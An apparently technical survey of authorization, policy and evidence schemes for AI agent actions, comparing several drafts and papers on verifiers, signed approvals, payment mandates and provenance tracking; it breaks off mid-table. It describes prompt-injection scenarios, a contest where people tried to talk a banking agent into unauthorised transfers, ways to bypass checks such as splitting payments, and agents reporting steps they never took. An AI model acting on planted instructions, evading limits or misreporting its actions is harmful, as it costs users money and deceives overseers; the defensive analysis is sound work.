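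Errico illustrates this with an agent whose user asked for a summary of third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent has queried the customer database and now tries to send an email with the subject "Customer Data" to an outside partner. The user is allowed to send such emails, and the agent had access to the database. But the context shows that the session contains personal data and that the summary was meant for internal readers. A rule that forbids external email after access to personal data therefore blocks the message. A company using ACS could write the same rule only if its host already tracked what the agent had read.

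Context can change a verdict in either direction. The paper's abstract names three special classes of action, and the body adds a fourth for cases where the context doesn't determine the verdict.

| Class | Starting rule | What the context shows | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always blocked | Not considered | Deny | Deleting the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allowed | The action conflicts with the request | Deny | Emailing a partner after reading customer data |
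| Context-dependent allow | Denied | The action fits the request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting test data the user asked to remove |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little, or contradictory signals | Suspend | Changing a password outside the usual maintenance hours |

The `defer` class handles missing information more carefully than an ordinary Rego rule. If a rule refers to a context field that the session doesn't yet contain, an AARM system must suspend the action, and by default it must deny the action if nobody resolves the deferral in time. If the system can't classify a piece of data, it must treat the data as having the highest sensitivity level. A forgotten confidentiality label would therefore lead to a delay or a denial instead of a leak. These requirements also cause more interruptions, and Errico lists fatigue from approvals and deferrals as an open problem.

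AARM does consider purpose, but it gets the purpose from the user's request, not the agent. An optional part of the specification measures how far the agent has strayed from that request. Software converts the request and the action into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and computes 1 minus their cosine similarity. The result is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Errico wants systems to track this distance over many steps, because an agent can drift even without an attacker. An agent asked to prepare for a client meeting might go from the client's records to the client's emails, then to a competitor's prices, and finally to confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for each step.

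It is unknown whether the measure works. The sample record for the sales email gives a distance of 0.72, but this number is an illustration, and Errico leaves each deployment to find its own threshold. The measure may also miss small changes with large effects. An email sending the sales summary to the leadership may differ from one sending it to an attacker only in the address, so their distances from the request could be almost the same. An exact rule about recipients is more dependable in such cases.

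### Four places to put an AARM system

AARM describes four architectures and doesn't prescribe a product. The architectures differ in what the system can observe and how easily an agent can bypass it.

| Architecture | Where the check runs | What it sees | Resistance to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | On a server between the agent and its tools | Structured calls and results, and the user's request only if someone passes it on | High, if all tool traffic goes through it |
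| SDK instrumentation | Inside the agent runtime | The request, the conversation, the agent's memory and any visible reasoning | Medium, because other code can call a tool directly |
| Kernel monitor | In the operating system | File access and network connections, without their meaning | Very high |
| Vendor integration | On the platform of a company that hosts the agent | Whatever the vendor exposes | Depends on the vendor |

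A kernel monitor is the hardest architecture to bypass, but it has the least information about the action. It can block a connection to a known malicious server, but it can't tell whether an encrypted connection carries a sales report or customer data. Errico therefore does not accept a kernel monitor alone as AARM-compliant and recommends it as a backstop behind one of the other architectures. For agents such as ChatGPT, which run entirely on the vendor's servers, the company using them depends on the vendor to offer a hook that waits for the verdict.

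SDK instrumentation gives the richest view but fits poorly with Errico's threat model, which treats the agent framework as untrusted. A check inside the framework has to rely on the framework for the user's request and for the call that triggers the check.

An AARM-compliant system must also bind each action to the people and accounts behind it and issue a signed receipt for every action, including those it denies. The paper contains no experiment. Errico, listed as an independent researcher, estimates that simple rules take less than a millisecond and that embeddings may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but leaves measurement to future implementers.

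### The Open Agent Passport: a signed decision for each call

The Open Agent Passport puts much of what the policy needs into a credential issued before the agent starts. Uchibeke's sample passport belongs to a research agent that may fetch web pages, read files and charge payments. The passport limits each payment to $5,000 and restricts the agent to certain web domains. A registry signs the passport, so the agent can't raise its own limits.

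A separate file, the policy pack, contains the rules for one kind of action. The pack for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and denies the refund if any of them falls outside the passport's limits. The reason code is the closest the design comes to a stated purpose, but it only has to match an entry on an approved list. Uchibeke has published 21 packs, for actions ranging from reading files to reviewing contracts.

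When the agent calls a tool, the verifier works through the following checks and denies the call at the first failure:

1. The passport is active.
2. The passport includes the capability that the call needs.
3. A policy pack exists for that capability.
4. The registry has verified the agent's identity to the level the pack requires.
5. The call breaks none of the pack's rules.

If the passport also requires approval, the verifier escalates the call to a person, although the reference software doesn't implement this step yet. Otherwise, the verifier allows the call. In every case, it signs a record of the call and the verdict, with a code that explains any denial. An outside auditor can then confirm which decision the verifier made without relying on the agent's account or an ordinary log that someone might have edited.

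The passport handles limits well but accounts poorly for the circumstances of an action. If the research agent acted on the stranger's Slack message, the sample passport wouldn't stop the $500 payment. Uchibeke acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against harmful actions within the agent's authorised scope. The current version also evaluates each call separately, so an attacker could split a large transfer into several small ones. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals to catch this.

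### Results from the Vault and the speed tests

Uchibeke's live test took place in the Vault, a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The contest recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions. The success rates given earlier for the permissive and restrictive policies come from its easiest and hardest levels.

At the easiest level, the model's own refusals helped little. It refused to request the transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, about a quarter. The other 586 reached the verifier, which allowed all but five because the policy permitted almost everything.

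The result for the hardest level is harder to interpret because the paper describes that level's policy in two ways. In one passage the agent has no capabilities and a limit of $0, while in another the policy permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the first description is correct, the verifier would have rejected every transfer, so the success rate had to be zero. The reasons for denial give some support to this description, since 1,453 of the contest's 2,419 denials were for a missing capability. Under either description, the contest didn't measure how many legitimate transfers the policy would have blocked.

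Uchibeke notes other limits of the contest. Participants chose their own levels, mostly used persuasion rather than technical attacks, and all faced the same banking scenario. The contest does offer some evidence that the verifier fails closed in live use. The verifier denied 173 calls because they had missing or malformed fields, and a less careful design might have let them through.

A second test measured speed, with 1,000 requests in each of five configurations. The four cloud configurations had median times of 53 or 54 milliseconds, excluding network time. Running the verifier locally was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process. Tools often take 200 milliseconds to several seconds to run, so the delay would be tolerable for most agents. Both tests evaluated software from APort, the company Uchibeke founded.

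### Faramesh: one form for equal actions

A policy can also fail because the same action arrives in different forms. One agent might ask to `deploy` the service `payments` to `prod`, and another to `release` it to `production`. A rule that looks for the word `deploy` would miss the second request.

Faramesh translates both into a canonical action, which has a fixed set of fields for the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, scope of possible damage and context. During translation, it discards the agent's written justification and reasoning, because Fatmi considers them neither stable nor authoritative. It then computes a hash of the result. Two requests with the same effect should have the same hash, and the policy should treat them alike.

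The policy can permit, defer or deny an action. If it permits the action, Faramesh issues a signed permission that contains the hash, and the tool must refuse to run without that permission. A permission to email one person therefore doesn't work for an email to someone else. When a person approves a deferred action, the approval becomes part of the system's state and Faramesh evaluates the action again, so the approval doesn't override the policy. The company can also test a new policy on old decisions without repeating the actions.

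The translation requires judgement about which differences matter. In Fatmi's example, three versions of the same email receive one hash, even though one has an extra space at the end of its text. Ignoring the space is harmless in an email, but in some file names or program code it would change the action.

Fatmi ran the main tests on one Apple M1 computer with generated requests. With 256 policies, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. This is much faster than Uchibeke's result, but Faramesh ran as a single local process, so the comparison is not fair. In a consistency test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced the same hash. In another test, Faramesh denied or deferred all 200 requests made during simulated timeouts and shutdowns.

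Fatmi also tried to get around the system. Direct calls to a tool, calls through a different SDK and reused permissions each failed in all 10,000 attempts, and permissions from an outdated policy failed in all 50,000. When 64 processes submitted a million copies of the same request, the request never ran twice. These tests used a tool that Fatmi had built to reject calls without a valid permission. They show that the mechanism works when tools check for permissions, which an ordinary email server would not do unless someone modified it.

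Fatmi's coverage figures don't fit with the other results. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid permission or did not run, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 during the bypass tests. Taken literally, these figures mean that about 7 and 13 in every 10,000 attempts, respectively, ran without a valid permission, although the bypass tests list no successes. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate probes and malformed requests. That explains why those requests had no permission, but not why they count as having run.

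A larger run used 50,000 actions and up to 1,024 policies. Fatmi concludes that the overhead depends on the size of the action and the number of rules, not on the complexity of the model. But a generator produced the actions, so the run could not compare models. Fatmi works at The Faramesh Labs, which shares its name with the system, and so has an interest in the results.

### What the policy cannot see

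Leaving out the agent's account of an action removes a source of deception, but it also removes information about what caused the action. If the bill-paying agent reads both a genuine invoice and the stranger's Slack message before it requests the $500, the runtime can record that both texts reached the model but can't determine which one led to the payment. Blocking every payment after the agent has read an untrusted message would stop many ordinary bills from being paid, while ignoring such messages would let the fraud through.

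The host could look for a better fact, such as a finance department approval. But the call contains only the amount, so the host doesn't know which invoice to look up. In a PIC proposal, the claim identifies the invoice by citing an approval for invoice 123. A company that prefers runtime facts would have to redesign the payment tool to require an invoice number. The host could then check the approval without asking the agent for a justification. This works well for a tool the company controls, but is harder to apply to a shell or a general email tool.

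The same limit applies to Fatmi's discussion of email. One reason Fatmi gives for using canonical actions is that a receipt for one customer and a message in a bulk marketing campaign can use identical calls to the email service. But if the recipient, text and context fields are all the same, the canonical actions and verdicts are also the same. To distinguish the two messages, the host has to add something, such as the number of similar messages the agent has already sent. Fatmi says elsewhere that judging whether an intent is correct is outside the system's scope.

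The gap also affects people who review escalated actions. If the email agent proposes sending a quote to the buyer, ACS can pass the decision to an employee, who may see the address and the text but not the agent's reason for sending it. AARM would show the reviewer the user's original request, which often makes the reason clear, but an agent that runs on a schedule may have no such request.

ACS fixes the snapshot's place in the policy input but leaves its contents to the host. A policy that needs the user's request or a document's sensitivity works only with hosts that collect that information and give it the name the policy expects. With the common layer, the company does not have to rewrite the policy for each framework, but it still has to write the code that gathers the facts.

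Nothing in ACS prevents the host from also including the agent's explanation in the snapshot. A cautious company might use the explanation only to make a verdict stricter. For example, it could send a payment to a person for review when the agent's stated reason doesn't match the invoice, but never allow a payment because the reason sounds good. A hijacked agent could still lie to avoid the extra review, but it could not get approval for anything the policy wouldn't already allow based on the runtime's facts alone.

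## The view that portable evidence matters more than a common proposal

Facts from a runtime are useful to the company that controls it, but an outsider has less reason to believe them. Suppose a property manager's agent asks a payment company to pay a contractor $4,000 for invoice 7781. The request goes to the payment company's gateway, a server that checks and carries out requests, and the money comes from the landlord's account. Eight months later, the landlord's auditor asks who authorised the payment.

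Each company can produce a log. The auditor took no part in the payment and can't simply trust either log, because each company would prefer a log that shows the other at fault. The property manager may also have changed its runtime or gone out of business. In *The EMILIA Protocol*, Schrock (2026) designs an architecture for such cases and points out that a log an operator controls is not enough to prove anything against that operator.

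Supporters of portable evidence would standardize how companies check and combine the signed documents that travel with an action, such as approvals and permits. Each runtime could keep its own way of describing the action.

### Why leave each runtime's format alone

A common proposal format would not answer the auditor's question. A PIC proposal would show what the agent claimed, and an ACS snapshot would show what the host chose to record. The auditor would find the signed approval the most useful part of the PIC proposal, but could check it just as well without the rest.

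Translation can also destroy evidence. If an adapter rewrites an approval in a common format, the original signature no longer verifies, so the auditor has to trust the adapter.

The documents also record different facts. A credential identifies a program, a delegation record shows who gave it authority, a permit records a policy decision, and an approval shows that someone signed off on an action. If a common schema reduced all of these to a single `authorized` field, a valid credential could be mistaken for a manager's approval. Schrock regards this kind of confusion as the main way such a system fails.

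Wang's Proof-Carrying Agent Actions also relies on evidence that outlasts the runtime. But Schrock does not think every action needs such evidence. A company that acts only within its own systems, and never has to convince an outsider, can use ordinary authentication and logs.

### How the EMILIA drafts tie evidence to one payment

EMILIA is a family of drafts by Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol, Inc. The gateway first writes its own description of the payment, based on what it is about to do. It may not copy the amount or the destination from the agent's request without checking them. The description could look like this illustration, which uses a payment type that Schrock defines in *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (2026):

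```json
{
  "action_type": "payment.release.1",
  "amount": "4000.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "beneficiary_account": "sha256:(hash of the account number)",
  "payment_instruction_id": "7781"
}
```

The gateway converts this description to a standard sequence of bytes, hashes the bytes and puts the hash in a short identifier called the CAID. The payment type requires all four fields below `action_type`, so changing the amount or the account changes the identifier. Schrock contrasts this with a hash of `{"action": "wire"}`, which looks precise but doesn't cover the amount, currency or recipient.

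Schrock's *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (2026) sets the order of the remaining steps. Applied to the $4,000 payment, they are:

1. The gateway checks each document with the verification program for that document's own format, using keys that the gateway has chosen. It ignores any document that fails.
2. It compares the action in each valid document with its own description. If a document uses another format, the gateway applies a mapping that it has reviewed in advance, which copies or hashes particular fields into the common description. A missing or ambiguous field counts as a failure to match.
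3. It tests whether the matching documents meet its requirement. The sample requirement in Schrock's *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026) is `ep-quorum AND policy-permit`, meaning an approval by several people and a permit from a policy system. The approval may be at most five minutes old and the permit at most ten, and the permit must refer to that exact approval.
4. It applies its own policy, which can still refuse the payment.
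5. It marks the approval as used in a store that all its servers share, so that no other server can use the same approval.
6. It records that it is about to send the payment, sends it, and classifies the result as executed, failed or indeterminate.

Comparing the actions closes a gap in PIC, whose verifier accepts a valid approval without checking that it supports the claim. With this comparison, an approval for $400 can't support a payment of $4,000 because their identifiers differ. An attacker also can't combine a genuine permit for one payment with a genuine approval for another.

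The requirement has to come from the gateway's configuration. Otherwise, the agent could attach a weak requirement that its own evidence meets. People who write these requirements should use parentheses, because under the drafts, `AND` and `OR` have equal priority and are evaluated from left to right. `permit OR receipt AND quorum` therefore means `(permit OR receipt) AND quorum`, so a permit alone fails, although it would pass under the rules of most programming languages.

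If the gateway sends the payment and the bank never replies, the result is indeterminate because the money may already have moved. A second attempt could bring the total to $8,000, so Schrock forbids a retry until an authenticated record from the bank shows what happened.

The design still needs part of a common schema. The runtimes can keep their own formats, but the companies have to agree on a definition of the payment or on mappings to it. Schrock describes two adapters from one project that hashed the same arguments under different field names, so their identifiers never matched. A mapping can also omit an important field. If the property manager's format marks a payment as monthly and the mapping ignores that field, approvals for a monthly payment and a single payment look the same.

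Other authors have proposed different ways to link evidence to actions. Thallapelly (2026) derives an action identifier for a token in which a hardware-stored key attests that a particular person authorised one action. Etcheverry defines a separate action reference hash. Different schemes can give the same action different identifiers, so a gateway has to compare identifiers within each scheme.

### What the auditor can check eight months later

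The auditor needs the approval itself. In Schrock's *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), each approver signs a record with their key before the action runs. The record contains the action's hash, a reference to the policy, the intended recipient and the period in which the approval is valid. The finished receipt also contains the record of its use and proof that it appears in a log. The auditor can check all of this offline, using a directory and log keys obtained independently of the agent.

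The gateway can also save a replay record of its decision, with the requirement, the time and the result of each check. Another program given the same inputs must reach the same result. Schrock acknowledges that the replay record alone can't prove its facts were true, so the auditor still needs the underlying documents and the lists of trusted keys from that day.

A signature method may also become weak during the five or six years that some rules require companies to keep such records, as Schrock (2026) notes in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*. Schrock proposes timestamping the old evidence again with a stronger method before that happens.

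With all this, the auditor could establish that keys registered to two of the property manager's employees were used to approve this exact payment shortly before it ran. The signatures don't prove that the employees read what they signed, or that the landlord had allowed the property manager to spend the money. Showing the landlord's permission requires a record of delegated authority.

### The Agent Authorization Envelope

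The landlord could grant that authority with an Agent Authorization Envelope, a signed credential that states what an agent may do, within what limits and for how long. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, requires three blocks. This shortened version of Kroehl's example is for an agent that books travel:

```json
{
  "mandate": {
    "actions": ["read", "book", "pay"],
    "purpose": "Travel booking on behalf of principal"
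  },
  "constraints": {
    "max_transaction_value": {
      "value": 500, "currency": "USD", "required": true
    },
    "rate_limit": {
      "value": 10, "window": "PT1H", "required": false
    }
  },
  "validity": {
    "not_before": "2026-05-20T10:00:00Z",
    "not_after": "2026-05-20T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The company that receives the envelope checks the issuer's signature and sends the agent a fresh challenge, which the agent must sign with its own key. A thief with only a copy of the envelope can't answer the challenge. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new envelope may only narrow the original, so it can't add actions, raise the spending limit or extend the period.

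An issuer can also add grants, which set conditions for a particular type of action. A grant can allow an action, hold it for a later decision or forbid it. It can require, for example, an exact recipient and an amount between 0 and 1,000. The receiving company returns its verdict with a list of every condition it tested. Kroehl requires any two verifiers to produce byte-identical results from the same envelope and transaction, so an auditor can repeat the decision later.

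The $500 limit applies to each transaction, so three payments of $400 all pass even though they total $1,200. The rate limit permits ten actions an hour, which allows payments of up to $5,000 an hour and about $40,000 over the eight hours. But because the rate limit has `"required": false`, a company whose software doesn't recognise it may ignore it.

Limits are harder to enforce when an agent deals with several companies. An issuer can mark an envelope as single-use, but each company keeps its own record of use, so the agent could present the same envelope once to each. Schrock similarly argues that a signed spending limit can't control total spending unless everyone who accepts it draws on one shared balance.

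### The Agent Action Capsule

An envelope and an approval show what someone permitted, while an Agent Action Capsule records what happened. The capsule builds on SCITT, an IETF framework in which companies register signed statements in logs that they can add to but not change. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires a capsule for every decision, including refusals, because a log of successful actions can't show that a check ever blocked anything.

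If the gateway sends the $4,000 payment and receives no reply, the capsule records the status as `dispatched`. The status `confirmed` requires a hash of the bank's response. If the response arrives later, it goes into a separate signed statement, and the original remains unchanged. Another field distinguishes `gate_executed`, where the gate observed the execution directly, from `runtime_claimed`, where the capsule relies only on the runtime's report. A capsule may report that a person made the decision only if a person did, so an automatic approval doesn't qualify.

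These rules stop careless overstatement more reliably than fraud. The basic check confirms only that the response hash is present and has the right form, so a dishonest producer could hash an invented response, despite Mih's claim that a producer cannot present an attempt as a completion. A producer could also fail to write a capsule at all. An auditor can detect the gap left by deleting a capsule from a linked series, but can't detect a missing capsule this way if it was never written.

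This table compares the three kinds of record for the landlord's payment.

| Record | When someone signs it | Who signs it | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Authorization Envelope | Before the agent begins work | The landlord or a registry | What the agent was allowed to do |
| EMILIA authorization receipt | Before the payment | Each approver | Whose keys approved this exact payment |
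| Agent Action Capsule | After the decision, and after any attempt to pay | The company that records the action | Whether the payment ran, failed or never started |

The IETF has endorsed none of these designs. SCITT is a published specification, RFC 9943, but the capsule is an individual proposal to the SCITT working group. In July 2026, the IETF's page for Schrock's Action Evidence Boundary listed it as an individual draft with no assigned route to publication. Its first version appeared on 21 July, and Schrock had reached revision 05 by 31 August. The EMILIA, envelope and capsule drafts described here expire between 7 January and 10 March 2027 unless renewed.

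There is also little independent evidence of use. Kroehl reports that the envelope comes from a system in production since March 2026. Schrock has reference code for several parts of EMILIA, but cautions that this doesn't show that different vendors' products work together.

### A ticket purchase with a $200 limit

Payments are the most developed domain for portable evidence. A card purchase already involves a merchant, a card network and a bank that keep separate records and have established ways to settle disputes. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google, in March 2026. In April 2026, the two companies contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind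 passkeys.

AP2 records the user's authority in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what to buy, and a payment mandate covers how to pay. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says each mandate starts open, with the user's limits, and closes once the purchase is final. Verifiable Intent provides the proof, which the FIDO Alliance describes as one tamper-resistant record of the user's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction.

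Suppose a user wants two concert tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m. and will pay at most $200. With the two designs together, the purchase could work like this:

1. Before going to bed, the user confirms the instruction with a fingerprint. The open checkout mandate covers two tickets for the concert, and the open payment mandate allows up to $200 from one card.
2. At 3 a.m., the agent finds tickets for $92 each, and the merchant finalises a checkout for $184.
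3. The mandates close. They now authorise exactly $184 for that particular checkout.
4. The merchant, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each verify the authorisation. The merchant and the bank may see different parts of the record, which protects the user's privacy.

If the merchant then adds a $24 booking fee, the total becomes $208. The closed payment mandate doesn't cover that amount, and a new one would exceed the user's limit by $8. The agent also can't move the $184 authorisation to a different basket, because the mandate is tied to the checkout. It could buy a second pair of tickets for another $184 only if the limit applies to each purchase rather than to total spending.

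The merchant doesn't need to know which runtime the agent uses, and that is a reason to leave runtime formats alone. But the mandates are themselves a common format for purchases. They work because everyone already agrees on what a merchant, a price and a card are, and no similar agreement exists for an arbitrary shell command.

Both designs have kept developing since FIDO took them on. Google released AP2 version 0.2 alongside the contribution, adding support for purchases while the user is absent, like the one above. The FIDO Alliance assigned the payment specifications to its Payments Technical Working Group. Kaushik published the explanation of open and closed mandates in late May and presented the standards as work in progress.

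### When the evidence is valid and the action is harmful

Suppose a fraudster posing as the contractor emails the property manager new bank account details. Two employees believe the email and approve the $4,000 payment. The gateway is about to pay the account they approved, so the identifiers match and every signature is valid. The landlord's money goes to the fraudster, and the evidence accurately shows who approved the transfer. Schrock accepts this limit, writing that meeting an evidence requirement does not prove an action "lawful, safe, wise, or correctly executed".

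A similar problem can arise without a careless approver. A web page with planted instructions might lead the ticket agent to a reseller charging $199 for poor seats. If the user's mandate did not restrict the seller or the seats, the purchase would be within the mandate's limits. In a dispute, the signed record might count against the user, because it proves they agreed to spend up to $200.

Required evidence does prevent attacks in which nobody with authority has approved the action, such as the stranger's Slack message. To catch the false bank account, the gateway needs facts about the payment, such as whether the account is new. A policy could then require a person to telephone the contractor before the first payment to any new account. The EMILIA steps allow such a policy, but the gateway has to supply both the policy and the facts, much as a host does under ACS.

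Signed approvals also suit infrequent actions better than frequent ones. A company can ask two people to approve a $4,000 payment, but it can't ask them to approve each of the hundreds of commands a coding agent may run in a day. Schrock and Errico both list fatigue among the weaknesses of human approval. An envelope avoids repeated requests by granting authority in advance, but the agent can then misuse that authority until the envelope expires or the issuer revokes it.

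Capsules alone would not have stopped the fraudulent payment, for the reason PIC's supporters give about receipts. A capsule could still show that a check had not run, and this might lead the company to block the next payment to the same account. Revoking the approval after the payment would not reverse the transfer. Schrock treats a refund as a new action that needs its own approval and record of the result.

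## Whether a verifier can believe what the record says

In the contractor fraud, the approvals were genuine but the facts behind them were false. An agent's own record can fail in the same way. A schema check confirms that a proposal has an impact class from the permitted list and a claim with an evidence ID. It doesn't confirm that either is accurate, so an agent that is mistaken, manipulated or dishonest can submit a false proposal that passes the check.

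A record can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that invent a missing parameter value and treat the call as valid, and agents that report steps they never carried out. Such an agent could cite a check of invoice 123 that it never made. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user asks an agent to request $30, and the agent proposes `money_transfer`, which sends money instead. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes an error that is harder to notice, in which the agent follows a workable series of tool calls towards a goal the user never had. The stated purpose, tool and arguments could all agree, so nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

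Manipulation is worse for the verifier, because an attacker who controls the model can choose the false content that the verifier's rules reward.

### Who could vouch for each kind of content

**Intent.** Nobody outside the model can observe why it requested an action, so a verifier can only compare the stated intent with something else, such as the user's request or the call. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses a rubric that compares what an agent announces with what it then does, and an agent counts as consistent if the two match. The other labels cover an agent that calls a different tool, changes the parameter values, never makes the announced call, or makes a call that nothing in the conversation explains. The rubric would catch the $30 error if the agent had announced a request for money. But if an agent announces a payment for invoice 123 and then makes that payment, it counts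 as consistent even if the stranger's Slack message prompted the payment. To measure how accurately agents state their reasons, a researcher would need an independent record of those reasons, which operators don't have.

The verifier can often work out an action's impact without relying on the agent. `payments_send` moves money whatever label the agent writes, so an operator can keep a table that assigns an impact class to each tool. This matters in PIC because an agent that labels a payment `compute` would otherwise avoid the rule for high-impact actions. PIC Standard's v0.6.1 changelog mentions a step that resolves the impact from the tool's name. Such a table works well for narrow tools but poorly for a shell, where one command deletes a temporary file and another deletes the customer database. For a shell, the verifier also needs the arguments and, as with `git push`, facts that the arguments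 leave out.

**Provenance.** The runtime can record which texts reached the model, because it put them there, and the operator can decide in advance which sources to trust. Content that another program altered before it reached the model needs more care. IETF's *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a draft about recording such changes, distinguishes filters that always give the same output for the same input from AI systems that rewrite text. A verifier can rerun a filter and compare the results, but can't do that with an AI rewriter, so the draft requires signatures on both the rewriter's input and its output. If an AI summarized an email, the signatures would show which email went in and which summary came out, but someone would still have to judge whether the summary was faithful.

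**Claims.** These are the easiest to test, provided that someone has written the claim in a form that a program can compare with evidence. "Finance approved $500 for invoice 123" is such a claim, while "this supplier is reliable" is not. PIC's verifier reduces the result to a trusted or untrusted source. A finer vocabulary comes from Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, an individual IETF draft with four possible results. Suppose the agent claims that invoice 123 is unpaid:

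- `verified` means that the payment records support the claim.
- `contradicted` means that the records show a payment.
- `indeterminate` means that the check ran but didn't settle the matter, for example because two ledgers disagree.
- `not_evaluated` means that nobody checked.

If the ledger times out, the verifier has to attach the reason `instrument_failure`, so that nobody mistakes a broken check for a finding about the invoice. Krausz gives a real case of this confusion, in which two programs queried the same server over the same 19 days. The first counted 3,008 refusals for sending too many requests, while the second, which queried the server once a day, recorded none. The refusals therefore reflected the first program's behaviour rather than the server's.

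Krausz also lets a receipt include a hash of each source, so an auditor with the same files can repeat the check later. The published test of the four results is small. The developer of one verifier reports that it passed five public cases on 28 September 2026, and Krausz has not rerun them.

### How PIC stopped believing its own labels

The verifier in early versions of PIC was easy to bypass. PIC Standard's quickstart guide ran the verifier on a sample irreversible payment without the option that checks evidence, and the payment passed. Without that option, the verifier accepts the proposal's own labels, so an attacker who could get the model to request the $500 payment could also get it to write `"trust": "trusted"` beside the Slack message, which would satisfy the rule meant to stop the attack.

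In version 0.7.5, the strict mode `strict_trust` resets every label to `untrusted`, so only evidence that passes its check can make an input trusted. An attacker who could previously succeed by persuading the model now needs a file in the evidence directory or a signature from a key in the operator's keyring.

Operators must turn the mode on, so two companies running the same version can get opposite verdicts on the same Slack message. If the mode is on but the evidence check is off, every high-impact proposal fails, even those with genuine approvals, because nothing can restore the trust that the verifier removed. PIC Standard says the permissive mode will become "legacy and non-conformant" under PIC/1.0. The project postponed publishing test cases for the reset until after v0.8.0, and PIC Standard lists a security review of the reset among its requested contributions.

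### What a hash or a signature proves

According to PIC Standard, an agent that wants to pay $500 has to show evidence that the invoice is real. Neither of PIC's two evidence types quite shows that it is.

A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, so a forged invoice can pass too. The hash also doesn't connect the file to the payment. If the company paid invoice 123 in April, an agent could cite the same file for a second payment in May, and the hash would still match.

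A signature shows that the holder of the finance director's key signed certain words, but not that the director compared the invoice with an order or would still approve the payment today. The signed words may also not support the claim, as the $50 approval showed.

PIC has a draft that would close part of this gap. The finance director would sign an attestation object instead of a free-text statement. The object would contain hashes of the call's arguments, the claims and the intent, and v0.8.0 defines how to compute them. A signature over the arguments `{"amount": 500}` could not support a payment of $5,000. As of v0.8.0, the object's fields were provisional, the verifier didn't use the object, and signatures over plain text remained valid. Even a finished version wouldn't help against a forged invoice that fools the director. A signed hash of the intent would also prove only what purpose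 the director read, not why the agent acted.

### The same test for facts from the runtime

A policy layer such as ACS treats the snapshot its host passes in as true. Planted text can't rewrite the host's code, but the host can still pass in a false snapshot, which then produces the same wrong verdict every time.

Even the text of a call, the plainest runtime fact, can be unreliable, because the call passes through several programs between the model and the tool, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compared what each program received with what the model had sent. All ten runtimes it measured changed some calls. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Suppose a command deletes the folder `C:\temp\new`. In many programming languages, `\t` stands for a tab and `\n` for a new line, so one careless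 conversion would change the command's target. A verifier that read the original would have approved a different command from the one that ran.

Logs can hide the source of a failure. A judge that read only the recorded calls and results attributed 95.1% of the failures in production to the model, although the programs along the path had caused more than half of them. The paper's remedy is to deliver the call in a form that the faulty program can't alter, or else refuse to run it. In a commercial product, this recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved a changed call. Faramesh's signed permissions offer some of the same protection, because an altered call no longer matches the hash.

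### Measurements of provenance tracking

Recording which texts reached the model is easier than finding out which of them led to an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of finding out whether malicious content influenced a later call, an argument or the agent's memory. Researchers have begun to test defences built on this idea, often with AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks with attacks planted in them.

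*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) evaluates a monitor called ContrAgent, which tracks values that came from tool outputs and blocks later calls that use those values in ways its rules forbid. Across the pooled tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others put the attacker's text in its reply. The other 18% led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate values, so there was no suspicious target for the monitor to flag. For example, a planted message might persuade an agent to pay a real supplier twice.

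ContrAgent adds 0.16 milliseconds to each call, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a classifier or a filter that uses a language model. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, one version of ContrAgent let 11.1% of AgentDojo's main attacks succeed, and the agent completed 71.8% of tasks when no attack was present. The rates for competing defences come from AgentDojo's published results, not from new runs, and current models may behave differently.

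*AttriGuard* (2026) tries to identify the input that caused each call. If the cause is a tool's output and not the user's request, it blocks the call, even when the planted text imitates a user's command perfectly. The host didn't know which input had caused the call when the bill-paying agent had read both an invoice and a Slack message. On AgentDojo, *AttriGuard* reports a near-perfect defence with four models, and little loss of useful work, against four static attacks, whose wording doesn't adapt to the defence. Undefended agents resisted two of the four attacks better than the others, possibly because their developers had trained them on such well-known phrases.

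Some legitimate tasks are also hard to distinguish from attacks by looking only at what caused an action. A user who asks an agent to "pay the invoice in my inbox" wants an email to determine the amount and the recipient. A provenance rule has to allow the email to supply those values without allowing it to change the task.

### Different verifiers for the user, the agent, the tool and the delegation

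A single token or log entry often seems to prove several facts at once, and a receiving program may accept more than anyone has checked. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) proposes keeping such claims separate because different parties have to check them in different ways. The August revision is an individual draft that gives guidance to protocol authors and doesn't define a new format.

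The table applies this separation to the $500 payment. The choice of who checks each claim is illustrative.

| Claim | Who could check it | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
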